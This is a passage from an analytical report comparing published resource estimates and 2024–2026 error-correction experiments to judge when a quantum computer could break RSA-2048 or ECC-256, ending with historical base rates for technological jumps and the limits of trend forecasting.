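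Researchers have beaten such limits before, as they did in 2024 with the supposed minimum of 2,048 logical qubits. But if the current limits hold, the large cuts still available to a surface-code machine come from switching to designs already on paper, and they matter only if those designs can be built. Cain and colleagues see more room to reduce the runtime, which they think further advances could cut by more than a factor of ten.

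## Whether fewer qubits means an earlier machine

A machine with a tenth of the qubits is easier to build only if each qubit remains about as easy to make, connect and control. Babbush and colleagues doubt this is true of the high-rate designs. They think a plain grid of half a million qubits is better understood and probably more feasible than a more complicated device with fewer than 100,000, which may be harder to make with low enough error rates. Iceberg Quantum, whose February design they criticise, has since answered some of their objections. Neither side is neutral, since Babbush works at Google, which builds plain grids, and Iceberg designs high-rate machines.

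### Connections

On a surface-code chip, each qubit connects to its four nearest neighbours, and all the connections can lie in one plane without crossing. Babbush and colleagues count seven connections per qubit in the "bicycle" architecture, an earlier high-rate design, and ten in Iceberg's design. Some of these connections link distant qubits, and those in Iceberg's design can't all lie in one plane. As of spring 2026, nobody had demonstrated even the seven-connection layout on a superconducting device.

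The February design also didn't suit the fixed wiring of superconducting chips. Each qubit was connected to only a few others at any moment, but those connections changed during the calculation. The September version gives each qubit eight fixed connections and moves the stored data around within each block. Each step of the computation takes 30 rounds of error checks instead of 26. Webster and colleagues conclude that the February saving didn't depend much on ignoring the hardware's limits.

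Their reply deals with the changing partners, but the chip would still need twice as many connections per qubit as a surface-code chip, and some would still be long. It would have fewer connections in total, because 120,000 qubits with at most eight connections each need no more than about 480,000, while Gidney's grid of 900,000 qubits has about 1.8 million. The harder question, which a calculation can't settle, is whether a qubit with so many connections, some of them long and crossing, can keep the gate error rate of 0.1% that both designs assume.

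Neutral atoms avoid fixed wiring, but Xue and Covey note that checks between distant atoms make the necessary movements more demanding. They wrote in May 2026 that nobody had demonstrated even the most basic operations with high-rate codes.

### Decoding

Decoding means inferring errors from the checks. Many steps of a quantum program depend on earlier results, so slow decoding holds up the whole machine. Xue and Covey put the decoding time at about 1 millisecond for the surface code on one processor core, and at 30 to 100 milliseconds for high-rate codes.

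Webster and colleagues assume that their machine can act on a result within 10 microseconds, but they don't present a decoder that fast. One step of their September design takes about 30 microseconds. If every step had to wait 30 milliseconds for the decoder, the calculation would take about 80 years instead of one month. With a wait of 1 millisecond, it would take almost three years.

A single processor core is also too slow for the surface code, but Google has already decoded a small surface code in real time. Xue and Covey expect better decoders and better control of the atoms to bring operations on high-rate codes down to about a millisecond. That would be fast enough for their atoms, whose rounds take about that long anyway, but too slow for a superconducting machine. *Fast and accurate neural triage decoding of ultra-high-rate quantum LDPC codes* (2026) proposes a decoder based on neural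 networks.

Babbush and colleagues also object that nobody has simulated Iceberg's codes extensively. The full-size code should fail so rarely that a direct simulation would almost never produce a failure. Webster and colleagues therefore simulated smaller versions with distances of 4, 6 and 10, and extrapolated the trend to distance 24. They estimate 1.4 errors per billion billion steps for each logical qubit. Breaking RSA-2048 requires an error rate no higher than about one per hundred trillion steps, so the design would still work if the estimate were too low by a factor of several thousand.

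That is a comfortable margin for error in the fitted trend, but it is less reassuring about faults the simulation leaves out. For example, a simulation with standard random errors would not have predicted the correlated bursts that limited Google's repetition code.

Larger simulations now exist for other high-rate codes. In *Mitten Codes* (2026), Marin Ivezic, who writes about quantum security, describes work by Caltech and Oratomic on a code that stores 195 logical qubits in 975 data qubits. Ivezic reports that the researchers simulated 15 billion logical operations and saw two failures. The objection about missing simulations is therefore weaker than it was in the spring, at least for high-rate codes in general.

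### Fast-clock and slow-clock machines

Babbush and colleagues call superconducting, silicon and light-based machines "fast-clock", and neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines "slow-clock". They assume a round of error checks takes about 1 microsecond on a fast-clock machine and 100 microseconds or longer on a slow-clock machine. Measurement is the main delay for neutral atoms. According to Xue and Covey, reading an atom while keeping it cold enough to use again takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. A reading can take just 20 microseconds, but the machine may then need about a millisecond to cool the atom again or replace it.

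Slow rounds can also increase the number of qubits a machine needs. To break an ECC-256 key in nine minutes, Google's design uses about half a million magic states a second. Preparing each one takes 50,000 qubit-rounds, where one qubit-round is one physical qubit in use for one round. With rounds of 1 microsecond, preparing them occupies 25,000 physical qubits. With rounds of 100 microseconds, it would occupy 2.5 million, five times as many as Google's entire machine has.

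Designers of slow-clock machines generally accept a longer runtime instead. Estimates for ECC-256 show how much longer. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) describes a trapped-ion machine from the company IonQ, and Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* gives the runtimes for Oratomic's atoms. The last column multiplies qubits by days.

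| Design for ECC-256 | Physical qubits | Runtime | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, superconducting grid | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | under 8,000 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, cat qubits | 29,588 | about 1 hour | 1,300 |
| Häner and colleagues, trapped ions | 20,000 | 26 days | 520,000 |
| Oratomic, neutral atoms, faster version | 26,000 | 10 days | 260,000 |
| Oratomic, neutral atoms, smallest version | 10,000 | 3 years | 11 million |

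The smallest machine in the table has about a fiftieth of the qubits in Google's design but takes tens of thousands of times as long, so it would have to keep working for years. Adding 16,000 atoms cuts the runtime from three years to ten days, so the smallest possible machine is a poor guide to what somebody would want to build.

Reducing the number of logical qubits can backfire in a similar way. Babbush and colleagues cite a method for ECC-256 that needs 1,100 logical qubits, compared with 1,200 for their own, but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, compared with 90 million. A longer calculation needs each logical qubit to be more reliable, so saving 100 logical qubits this way would greatly increase the number of physical qubits.

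Babbush and colleagues criticised Iceberg's February design for taking nearly a month to break RSA-2048. The PostQuantum.com article *Pinnacle Architecture* points out that this is the expected total for several attempts, so the machine would not have to run continuously for a month. It also reports that Iceberg's revision of October 22, 2026 estimates 3.7 days with 72,000 qubits, or 5.0 days with 99,000 on superconducting chips. The superconducting estimate matches the runtime of Gidney's 2025 design with about a ninth of the qubits. Runtime is therefore no longer much of an objection to fast-clock versions, at least on paper, provided the decoder can keep up.

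It still applies to slow-clock versions. With millisecond rounds, the February design needs 9.5 million physical qubits, or 2.7 million at a gate error rate of 0.01%, which Webster and colleagues consider typical of trapped ions. Even the lower figure is more than Gidney's total for the surface code on a fast chip.

Runtime also matters when comparing these estimates with expert forecasts. The Global Risk Institute's survey uses a 24-hour limit, and none of the 2025 and 2026 designs with under a million physical qubits, including Gidney's, meets it at the design's headline qubit count. The cat-qubit design could finish in 1.25 hours, but with about 611,000 physical qubits instead of 22,593. An expert who gives a late date in the survey may therefore agree with someone who expects a slower machine sooner.

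### Bit flips

The cat-qubit design avoids most of the drawbacks of slow rounds, but it needs much better devices. Each qubit must go about 100 years between bit flips, even though the calculation takes only 3.14 days, because a flip in any one of them can spoil the result. With 22,593 qubits, a flip would occur somewhere in the machine about every 39 hours. Each attempt takes just under eight hours and the calculation needs about ten, so most attempts would finish without a flip. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the flips lengthen the runtime by about 11%.

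If each qubit instead went an hour between flips, the same machine would have about six flips a second, and no attempt would succeed. The version for such qubits therefore has a second layer of protection and about 45,000 qubits, roughly twice as many. That total is a rougher estimate because Pappalardo and colleagues worked out the full layout only for the smaller machine.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose a much easier intermediate test, a 512-bit problem that ordinary computers can already solve. It would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Even this test would need qubits that go about two months between flips, far longer than any measured so far.

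The cat-qubit estimate therefore depends mostly on one property of one device, so progress is easy to follow. But the headline figure of 22,593 qubits is a weak guide to when the machine could exist. The 45,000-qubit version is a better basis for a forecast because it requires an hour rather than a century.

### Defects

The designs discussed so far also assume that every qubit works. Ivezic (2026) criticizes Gidney's million-qubit machine for this in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*. About 1–2% of the qubits on current superconducting chips are defective, according to *Adaptive Deformation of Color Code in Square Lattices with Defects* (2026). At that rate, Gidney's machine would have 9,000 to 18,000 defective qubits. A distance-25 surface-code patch, which has 1,249 physical qubits, would contain 12 to 25, so hardly any patch would be free of defects.

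A single bad qubit can spoil the error checks around it. On a 156-qubit IBM chip, one qubit performed badly however often IBM recalibrated it. *Avoiding Defects within Heavy-Hexagon Architecture* (2026) reports that the four checks around it gave nearly random results, which erased the information about errors there. Experimenters can often place a small code on a good part of a chip, but this soon becomes impossible as the code grows. *Error-Corrected Memory and Logic on a Heavy-Hex Superconducting-Qubit Processor* (2026) notes that two bad qubits on the same chip lie in the middle of any distance-7 patch.

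The most detailed measurement of what defects cost comes from the University of Sydney and IBM. Drouet, Kolesnikow and colleagues (2026), in *Error correction on an array of superconducting qubits with defective components*, used a different IBM chip, with 120 qubits on a square grid. Its typical two-qubit gate error rate was 0.28%, but the worst connections had error rates of up to 17%. The researchers couldn't fit a standard distance-5 patch on the chip without including defects, so they compared four ways of dealing with them:

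| Treatment of the defects | Logical errors per round |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.49% |
| Tell the decoder where they are | 4.22% |
| Stop using the bad connections | 2.71% |
| Also remove a bad data qubit | 1.62% |

For one of the two kinds of stored state, excluding the defects cut the error rate by almost two-thirds, while giving the decoder information about them hardly helped. The improvement for the other kind was modest. Removing the data qubit also meant removing a whole row of the patch, which lowered its distance from 5 to 4 in one direction. The repaired patch performed almost as well as the best distance-3 patch on the chip, but a distance-3 patch uses only 17 physical qubits, compared with 49 for a full distance-5 patch.

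Leakage, as well as defects, seems to have held back the distance-5 patch, because this chip can't reset leaked qubits during a calculation. When Drouet and colleagues discarded the runs in which leakage was likely, the repaired distance-5 patch had an error rate of 0.98% for one kind of state, compared with 1.26% for the distance-3 patch. Discarding runs isn't practical in a long calculation.

Defects are even more harmful to logical gates. Many surface-code gates read a joint result from a group of checks, and the machine repeats the checks to make that reading more reliable. In an experiment that imitated this process, repetition didn't help while the defects were in use. Once the researchers excluded them, each further round reduced the failure rate by about 6%.

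Surface-code designs can partly work around defects. *LUCI in the Surface Code with Dropouts* (2025), which Gidney co-wrote, shows that an isolated broken connection or measuring qubit need not reduce the code's distance across the chip. It does halve the distance in time, so the machine needs about twice as many rounds to make a measurement equally reliable. A broken data qubit does reduce the distance across the chip. Recovering two lost steps of distance takes roughly 17% more physical qubits, based on the increase needed to go from distance 25 to 27. If defects stay rare and isolated, they seem to make a surface-code machine larger or slower without preventing it from working.

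The effect of defects on high-rate codes is less clear. A block in Iceberg's September design has 1,020 physical qubits, not counting the extra ones needed for computation. At today's defect rate, 10 to 20 of them would be defective. All 16 logical qubits in the block depend on the same hardware. The estimate of 120,000 qubits includes no spares.

Atoms of the same kind are identical, so they have no manufacturing defects, but a machine can lose them during a calculation. Xue and Covey estimate that replacing lost atoms and moving others over long distances would make each logical operation about 50% longer. Their main runtime estimate excludes this extra time, and their half-million total doesn't fully include the spare atoms.

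### Which savings need a new component

Gidney's reduction to under a million physical qubits assumes machines much like those already built. Babbush and colleagues consider this kind of hardware consistent with a scaled-up version of Google's processors. Defects will increase the number of qubits needed. The estimate has fallen a thousandfold since 2012, or about ten halvings, without requiring a new kind of qubit or connection. Going from Gidney's figure to the 22,593 cat qubits would take another five halvings, all of which depend on better devices.

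The high-rate designs for superconducting chips need long-range connections that don't raise the error rate, and a much faster decoder. The high-rate designs for atoms already have a way to connect distant qubits, but they need working logical operations on high-rate codes and faster measurement to finish the calculation in days instead of months. The cat-qubit design needs either far rarer bit flips or a second layer of error correction.

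A plain grid would need new components too. If a refrigerator holds about 100,000 superconducting qubits, Gidney's machine would probably need about nine refrigerators, joined by links that are still immature. Iceberg's latest superconducting design, with 99,000 qubits, could just fit into one refrigerator, as long as its extra wiring didn't reduce the capacity. Google is right that the smaller machine relies on undemonstrated hardware, but the larger machine does too, to some extent.

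Whether the smaller machine comes first depends on whether its new components take less time to develop than the extra ordinary qubits would take to add. Jaques counted 13.2 doublings between the hardware of 2025 and Gidney's machine, which puts that machine in about 2045 if the number of qubits doubles every 18 months. At that rate, a ninefold reduction in qubits would save nearly five years. To keep all of that saving, engineers would have to develop the connections and the decoder by about 2040, and chips with more connections would have to gain qubits as quickly as plain ones.

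If the number of qubits doubled every nine months instead, the plain machine would arrive in about 2035, and the new components would save a little over two years only if they were ready by about 2032. Someone who expects a million good superconducting qubits by the early 2030s therefore has little reason to count on high-rate codes for an earlier machine.

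## What the machines of 2024 to 2026 have shown

Experiments since 2024 support both views, depending on the measure. The best logical qubits now make hundreds of times fewer errors per round of checks, but the machines that produced these results still have only about a hundred physical qubits.

### Google's surface code

In August 2024, Google's researchers first clearly showed that a larger error-correcting code makes fewer errors. They used two superconducting chips, one with 72 qubits and the other, Willow, with 105. On Willow they compared a distance-7 logical qubit with four of distance 5 and nine of distance 3, spread over the same part of the chip. Averaging over the smaller logical qubits kept one unusually good or bad area from skewing the comparison.

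Each step in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The distance-7 qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, compared with 119 for the best of its physical qubits and 85 for a typical one. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* also reports that the factor was stable on the 72-qubit chip, staying close to an average of 2.18 in 16 repeats over 15 hours.

Decoding was less satisfactory. The best error rates came from decoders that processed the data afterwards. The live decoder, run on a distance-5 code, kept up with the chip, but each answer arrived 63 microseconds after the data, and a round takes 1.1 microseconds. Preskill notes that sending the data to the decoder adds about 10 microseconds. Each wait for a result during a computation would therefore last more than 60 rounds.

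### Quantinuum's colour code

In October 2026, Quantinuum reported a factor of about 12 per step instead of 2.14. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Helios, a machine with 98 trapped ions. The experiments used the colour code, a relative of the surface code that needs fewer physical qubits for the same distance.

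At distance 7, they stored a logical qubit in 73 physical ones in runs of 20 rounds. Three of 29,000 runs failed, or about one error in 200,000 rounds. With so few failures, the true rate could easily be almost twice as high, or 40% lower.

The next table compares the two machines. The Willow figures for distances 3 and 5 are calculated from its distance-7 result and the factor of 2.14.

| Distance | Willow: physical qubits | Willow: errors per round | Helios: physical qubits | Helios: errors per round |
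|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 0.65% | 13 | 0.055% |
| 5 | 49 | 0.31% | 37 | 0.0038% |
| 7 | 97 | 0.143% | 73 | 0.0005% |

Helios does 12 times better than Willow at distance 3, 80 times better at distance 5 and nearly 300 times better at distance 7. The error-correction formula predicts this widening gap when one machine's physical qubits are much further below the threshold than the other's. To match Helios's 73-qubit result with qubits of Willow's quality, Google would need distance 23, or 1,057 physical qubits.

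Part of the improvement came from removing a single fault, in which ions leak out of the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1 into six nearby levels. Quantinuum's engineers used lasers to push leaked ions back while the machine was cooling and moving its ions anyway, so the fix added no time. Compared with an earlier remedy used alone, it cut the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. The benefit grew with the size of the code, as it did when Google removed leakage from its chips and as Gidney's account of ceilings would suggest.

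In *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, Rojas (2026) quotes Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories calling the result "a significant milestone". Blume-Kohout thought a scaled-up version could become reliable enough for useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits.

The 73-qubit code only stored information, however, and Lavasani and colleagues decoded its errors afterwards. Their fastest decoders take up to half a millisecond per round, about a tenth of the time Helios needs to run one. Each run lasted only about a tenth of a second, whereas 200,000 rounds at roughly 5 milliseconds each would take about a quarter of an hour. The runs were therefore too short to reveal a fault that appears only after minutes. They were also too short to meet Jaques's milestone of a logical state that lasts more than a second, for which he specified other codes.

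Lavasani and colleagues did run logical gates on the smaller codes, applying random sequences of up to 209 two-qubit operations to a pair of logical qubits. The error per operation was 0.07% at distance 3 and 0.007% at distance 5, compared with 0.095% for two bare ions. A pair of distance-7 qubits would not have fitted on the machine.

These operations were all Clifford gates, which the colour code can perform with little overhead. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer also needs magic states. Lavasani and colleagues said the next step is a full computation with magic states and live decoding, in which errors still fall as the code grows.

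In December, Quantinuum announced a fault-tolerant computation on Helios that used a universal set of gates, with graphics processors decoding the errors as it ran (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). Showing that such a computation improves with code size would be a stronger result.

The company had also tested a more compact code in September. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, stored two logical qubits in one block and corrected errors while running gates on them. They measured error rates of 0.0046% per logical qubit per round and 0.028% per two-qubit gate. Their simulations suggest that better physical qubits could reduce the design's error rate to between one in a million and one in a hundred million.

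Machines made from neutral atoms have passed a similar barrier. In late 2024, Preskill wrote that atomic machines of both kinds could manage only a few rounds of error checks. By June 2026, Atom Computing had run repeated error correction on neutral atoms, as *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026) describes. The logical error rate fell as the company added physical qubits, according to Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026).

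### Google's magic states

Gidney's 2025 estimate for RSA-2048 relies on cultivation, a way of preparing magic states that takes fewer resources than the usual method, distillation. Distillation combines many poor magic states into a few good ones. Cultivation starts with a single state in a small code and checks it repeatedly. If any check fails, the machine throws the state away and starts again.

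Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues tried this on Willow in *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025), published in *Science* in October 2026. Without cultivation, the error was 0.44%, about the same as for a physical gate. Cultivation reduced it about 40-fold, to roughly 0.01%, even though the circuit used 216 two-qubit gates, each with a much higher error rate than that. About 8% of attempts passed all the checks, including the extra ones the team needed to measure such a small error.

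The researchers then moved the state into a distance-5 surface code, where a computation could use it. At that size, the code's own errors outweighed the improvement. Starr (2026), in *Google's Quantum Computer Just Achieved a Major Breakthrough With 'Magic States'*, describes this as the next problem to solve. A larger code would preserve the state better but would need more or better physical qubits.

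Breaking RSA-2048 requires magic states with an error rate of about one in ten billion, a million times lower than Google achieved. Some simulations in physics and chemistry could tolerate rates of one in a million to one in a hundred million. Gidney's estimate of the size of a code-breaking machine already assumed the use of cultivation, which had existed only in theory and simulation. The experiment therefore makes his estimate more credible but doesn't reduce it.

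### Correcting errors and detecting them

Some machines have far more logical qubits than Willow or Helios, but most of these qubits can only detect errors, not correct them. In September 2026, the company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 neutral atoms. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the code had distance 2. With such a code, a single error triggers a check, but several different errors would trigger the same one. The machine therefore can't identify which error to repair and has to discard the run. Correcting an error in an unknown place requires a distance of at least 3.

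Error detection needs few physical qubits, in this case fewer than three for each logical qubit. But runs with detected errors are discarded, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the computation.

The clearest example is a calculation that IBM and the University of Chicago first announced in July 2026. Rojas's article that December describes it as using 70 "error corrected" logical qubits, but *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) states that it used error detection. Of the 97 physical qubits, 70 carried the computation and 27 checked it.

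The calculation had 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, which would require magic states in a fault-tolerant machine. The team kept only the runs in which no check found an error, about one in 1,700. That lowered the effective gate error rate about tenfold. In 16 minutes, the machine produced 2,051 usable results with a fidelity of at least 28%, where 100% would mean a perfect match with the intended quantum state.

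If the calculation were twice as large and the qubits no better, the chance of a clean run would be squared, to about one in three million. The same number of runs would then yield about one usable result instead of 2,051. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection can't be scaled up indefinitely.

Other researchers soon used ordinary computers to calculate the exact probability of every result the machine produced, although Rojas writes that no supercomputer could check the calculation in a reasonable time. The IBM team then ran a harder version with 64 qubits arranged in a ring. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) reproduced that version on eight graphics processors in 864 seconds; the quantum computer took 870. The researchers' results had a fidelity of at least 91%, compared with a guaranteed 35%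 for IBM's.

Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness to the checks. T gates could go only where they wouldn't affect the checks, which in practice meant late in the circuit. In the 64-qubit version, only one of the 314 T gates came in the first 50 of the 73 layers. Late T gates add little to the computation needed to simulate the circuit on an ordinary computer.

Earlier records for logical qubits have the same limitation. Preskill lists experiments with 48 logical qubits on a 280-qubit device, 28 on a 256-qubit device and 12 on a 56-qubit device, all of which relied on discarding runs.

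Google discarded 92% of its magic states too, but that method does scale, because a machine prepares magic states separately and in advance. A failed attempt wastes only a little time and doesn't interrupt the main computation. Discarding becomes impractical when a single error anywhere ruins the whole calculation.

### What counts as a logical qubit

Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, propose a stricter definition. The first two work at Microsoft and the third at the company Qolab. They call a logical qubit scalable if it meets four conditions:

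- repeated error correction preserves it throughout the computation;
- it supports a universal set of fault-tolerant operations, with decoding fast enough for the program to react to results;
- it belongs to a family of codes in which adding physical qubits predictably lowers the error rate;
- there is a credible way to operate hundreds or thousands of such qubits without making them worse.

Microsoft was a partner in the experiments with 12 and 28 logical qubits, so its researchers are setting a standard that some of the company's own results don't meet. They also require the number of physical qubits to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the desired reliability. Taken literally, this would exclude the surface code, where the number grows with the square of that logarithm. They cite Google's surface-code experiments among the milestones, so they probably didn't mean it that strictly.

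The stored qubits on Willow and Helios met the first condition for as long as the experiments lasted, and the third at the sizes tested. Google and Quantinuum have demonstrated parts of the second, though mostly in separate experiments. Infleqtion's 30 qubits and IBM's 70 don't meet the first, because discarding a run doesn't preserve the qubit. The fourth is untested because no machine yet has enough physical qubits for hundreds of error-corrected logical qubits.

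Troyer and colleagues expect useful work to begin at 100 or more logical qubits with an error rate of about one in ten billion. If each machine's rate of improvement held for larger codes, one such logical qubit would take about 5,200 physical qubits of Willow's quality or about 430 of Helios's. Storing 100 would therefore take about 520,000 or 43,000 physical qubits, and computing with them would take more.

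### Which numbers jumped

The table below compares the main experiments. The gate error rates are approximate because the groups measured them differently. Google's rate comes from simulations that matched the chip's behaviour, and Infleqtion's comes from the 99.73% gate fidelity reported in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Infleqtion Advances Large-Scale Quantum Systems*.

| Date | Machine | Physical qubits used | Gate error rate | Logical qubits | Logical error | Correction or detection |
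|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Willow, storage | 101 | 0.2–0.3% | 1 | 0.143% per round | Correction |
| December 2025 | Google Willow, magic state | a distance-3 patch | 0.2–0.3% | 1 | 0.01% per state | Detection, 8% of attempts kept |
| July 2026 | IBM Boston | 97 | 0.1–0.2% | 70 | fidelity of at least 28% for the whole calculation | Detection, 0.06% of runs kept |
| September 2026 | Infleqtion Sqale | 80 | 0.27% | 30 | no comparable figure | Detection |
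| October 2026 | Quantinuum Helios, storage | 73 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.0005% per round | Correction |

The number of physical qubits hardly changes, and gate error rates vary only about threefold. The Willow paper noted in 2024 that the best machines with many qubits had already reached gate error rates of 0.1%, so the gates on Helios were not a sudden advance. The number of logical qubits changes far more, mainly because some groups correct errors and others only detect them.

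Among machines that correct errors, the logical error rate fell nearly 300-fold in 26 months, the only meaningful jump in the table. This supports the people who expect sudden gains, because a modest advantage in physical quality produced a much larger one in logical quality. But the two results come from different technologies, so the fall does not show how any single machine improved. Helios is also thousands of times slower per round, which matters for long computations.

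On Sevilla and Riedel's index, however, Helios scores only 0.025, with 98 physical qubits and a gate error rate of about 0.1%. That is roughly four times the score of the best machine of 2019, a doubling about every three and a half years, which is slower than Moore's law. If the score had grown at a constant percentage rate from 2019 to reach 1 in 2030, the model's median date, it would be about 0.15 by now. The score is low partly because the index makes strict assumptions, but Helios is in fact far too small for a long computation.

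The number of qubits may therefore become the main constraint on trapped-ion machines. Quantinuum's machine in Preskill's 2024 list had 56 qubits, and Helios has 98, which implies a doubling about every two and a half years. At that pace, reaching the 43,000 physical qubits needed to store 100 good logical ones would take more than 20 years. Better codes would shorten that time by reducing the number of physical qubits needed. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), a review, credits the company QuEra with about two physical qubits per logical qubit, though only for memory.

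### Roadmaps and deliveries

IBM's record shows the same split between size and quality. Its target is 100,000 physical qubits in 2033, already scaled back once. The IBM processors in the 2026 studies have 120 to 156 qubits. To get from 156 to 100,000 by 2033, IBM would have to double the number about every nine months.

IBM has roughly kept to its plans for gate quality. Martiel and colleagues simulated their calculation with the 0.1% gate error rate that IBM had planned in 2023, and the simulation reproduced the behaviour of the 97 qubits they had selected on the Boston chip. But the typical rate on the 120-qubit chip that Drouet and colleagues tested was still 0.28%.

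IBM has also delivered new kinds of chips. By September 2026 it had a second generation of Nighthawk, a processor with a square grid of qubits. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) used 78 of Nighthawk's qubits. IBM says that Loon, an experimental chip, has all the key processor components needed for fault tolerance. The 70-qubit calculation ran on Boston, although Rojas presents it as the result of Nighthawk and Loon.

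Infleqtion's target for 2026 was 10 logical qubits with error correction. Quantum Computing Report's *Infleqtion Unveils New Architecture to Achieve 1000 Logical Qubits by 2030* describes the company as ahead of schedule because it had already achieved 12. But those 12 used error detection and corrected only for lost atoms, which is easier than correcting other errors because the machine can detect which atom is missing.

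In March 2026, Infleqtion was aiming for more than 30 logical qubits that year and more than 100 by 2028, according to The Quantum Insider's *Infleqtion Delivers the UK’s Only Operational 100-Qubit Quantum Computing System* (2026). The September experiment reached 30, again using error detection. At the same ratio of atoms to logical qubits, the company's goal of 1,000 logical qubits by 2030 would take about 2,700 atoms. If each logical qubit needed 73 physical qubits, like the one on Helios, the goal would take 73,000 atoms. A roadmap's logical qubit targets can't be used to measure progress towards a large machine unless they also include an error rate and specify whether the machine corrects errors or discards runs.

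## What past forecasts and earlier technologies suggest

Sevilla and Riedel's forecast assumes that no jump will interrupt the trend. To show the risk in that assumption, they cite AI Impacts' collection of historical cases, which covers 37 technological trends. They report that 32% of the trends had a robust discontinuity and that the rate of such discontinuities was 0.1% a year for each trend, though these figures mean something narrower than they seem to.

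### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust if its researchers judged that the advance clearly broke from a well-established trend. The 32% covers only large robust jumps, each worth at least 100 years of earlier progress. Smaller ones were more common:

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 (53%) |
| 10 years or more, robust | 16 (42%) |
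| 100 years or more | 15 (39%) |
| 100 years or more, robust | 12 (32%) |

A jump of between 10 and 20 years would be enough to move the 2020 forecast's median date for breaking RSA-2048 from 2050 into the 2030s, so 42% is the better figure for this question. It is probably still too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

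The yearly rate is harder to use because some of the trends go back thousands of years and include long periods with almost no records. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large robust jump within 30 years is about 3%. AI Impacts also gives a rate of 1.4% per data point. Sevilla and Riedel's data typically contained 11 record qubit counts in 13 years. If records continued at that pace, there would be about 25 more in 30 years, and the chance that at least one was a large robust jump would be about 30%. Including the smaller robust jumps would raise the two estimates to roughly 4% and 40%. The base rate is a weak guide because counting by year or by data point can change the estimate tenfold.

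Large jumps were also more common in some types of measure than in others. Of 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, 11 had a large jump. There were no large jumps in the six measures that came closer to what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day. Chess programs, image recognition and telecommunications, the cases nearest to computing, had no jump of even ten years.

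*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Aeroplanes then improved in both speed and range, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the ocean jumped by more than a century of progress at the previous rate, although no aeroplane had suddenly become much faster.

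Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this.

Error correction resembles these cases. Long calculations are impossible until logical qubits are good enough, and by then the machine may be able to do much more than the previous record. Jaques's 18-month timeline describes a similar jump, in which RSA-2048 is broken three years after the first factoring record. The historical cases suggest that steady hardware progress can lead to a sudden change in usefulness, and that forecasters can see it coming if they follow the hardware.

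The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, shows the risk of judging a technology by one measure. It cut the time for a short message from more than a week to less than a day. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Judging quantum computers only by the number of qubits they need carries a similar risk, because the designs for breaking RSA-2048 with the fewest qubits would take decades to finish.

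A jump does not show how fast progress will be afterwards. In 1987, a new material raised the highest temperature at which a superconductor works by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have, and the rate of improvement then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

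### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Even without jumps, a trend becomes less reliable the further a forecaster extends it. According to Sevilla and Riedel, Farmer and Lafond (2016) found evidence that costs improved exponentially for many of the technologies they studied, including transistors, memory chips and DNA sequencing. This only partly supports the assumption that quantum hardware will improve exponentially, because people were already buying those products.

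Sevilla and Riedel would have liked to use Farmer and Lafond's model, in which a quantity grows at a constant average rate but with random variation. They had too few data points, and nobody had extended the model to two quantities at once. Its basic logic still shows why a 30-year forecast is so uncertain. In the simplest version, each year's growth varies independently around the average with a standard deviation of σ. If a forecaster estimates the average from m years of data, the variance of the forecast after t years is

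σ² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future variation and the second from error in the estimated average. With 13 years of data, the typical error is 2.3σ after four years and 10σ after thirty. If σ, the typical deviation from average growth in a year, is half a doubling, a 30-year forecast will typically be wrong by about five doublings, or a factor of 32.

Sevilla and Riedel's short-range test of their model does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the predicted ranges were so wide. Using data up to 2015, the model predicted a score for 2019 between 0.0000004 and 0.16. The true score of 0.006 fell inside that range, but almost any plausible score would have.

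### Whether the qubit requirement jumped

AI Impacts' definition gives a simple test for the estimates of what breaking RSA-2048 requires:

years ahead of trend = number of halvings × earlier halving time − years taken

| Step | Cut | Halvings | Earlier halving time | Time taken | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million to 20 million, 2019 | 8.5-fold | 3.1 | 30 months | 3 months | 7.5 |
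| 20 million to 0.9 million, 2025 | 22-fold | 4.5 | 14 months | 6 years | −0.7 |
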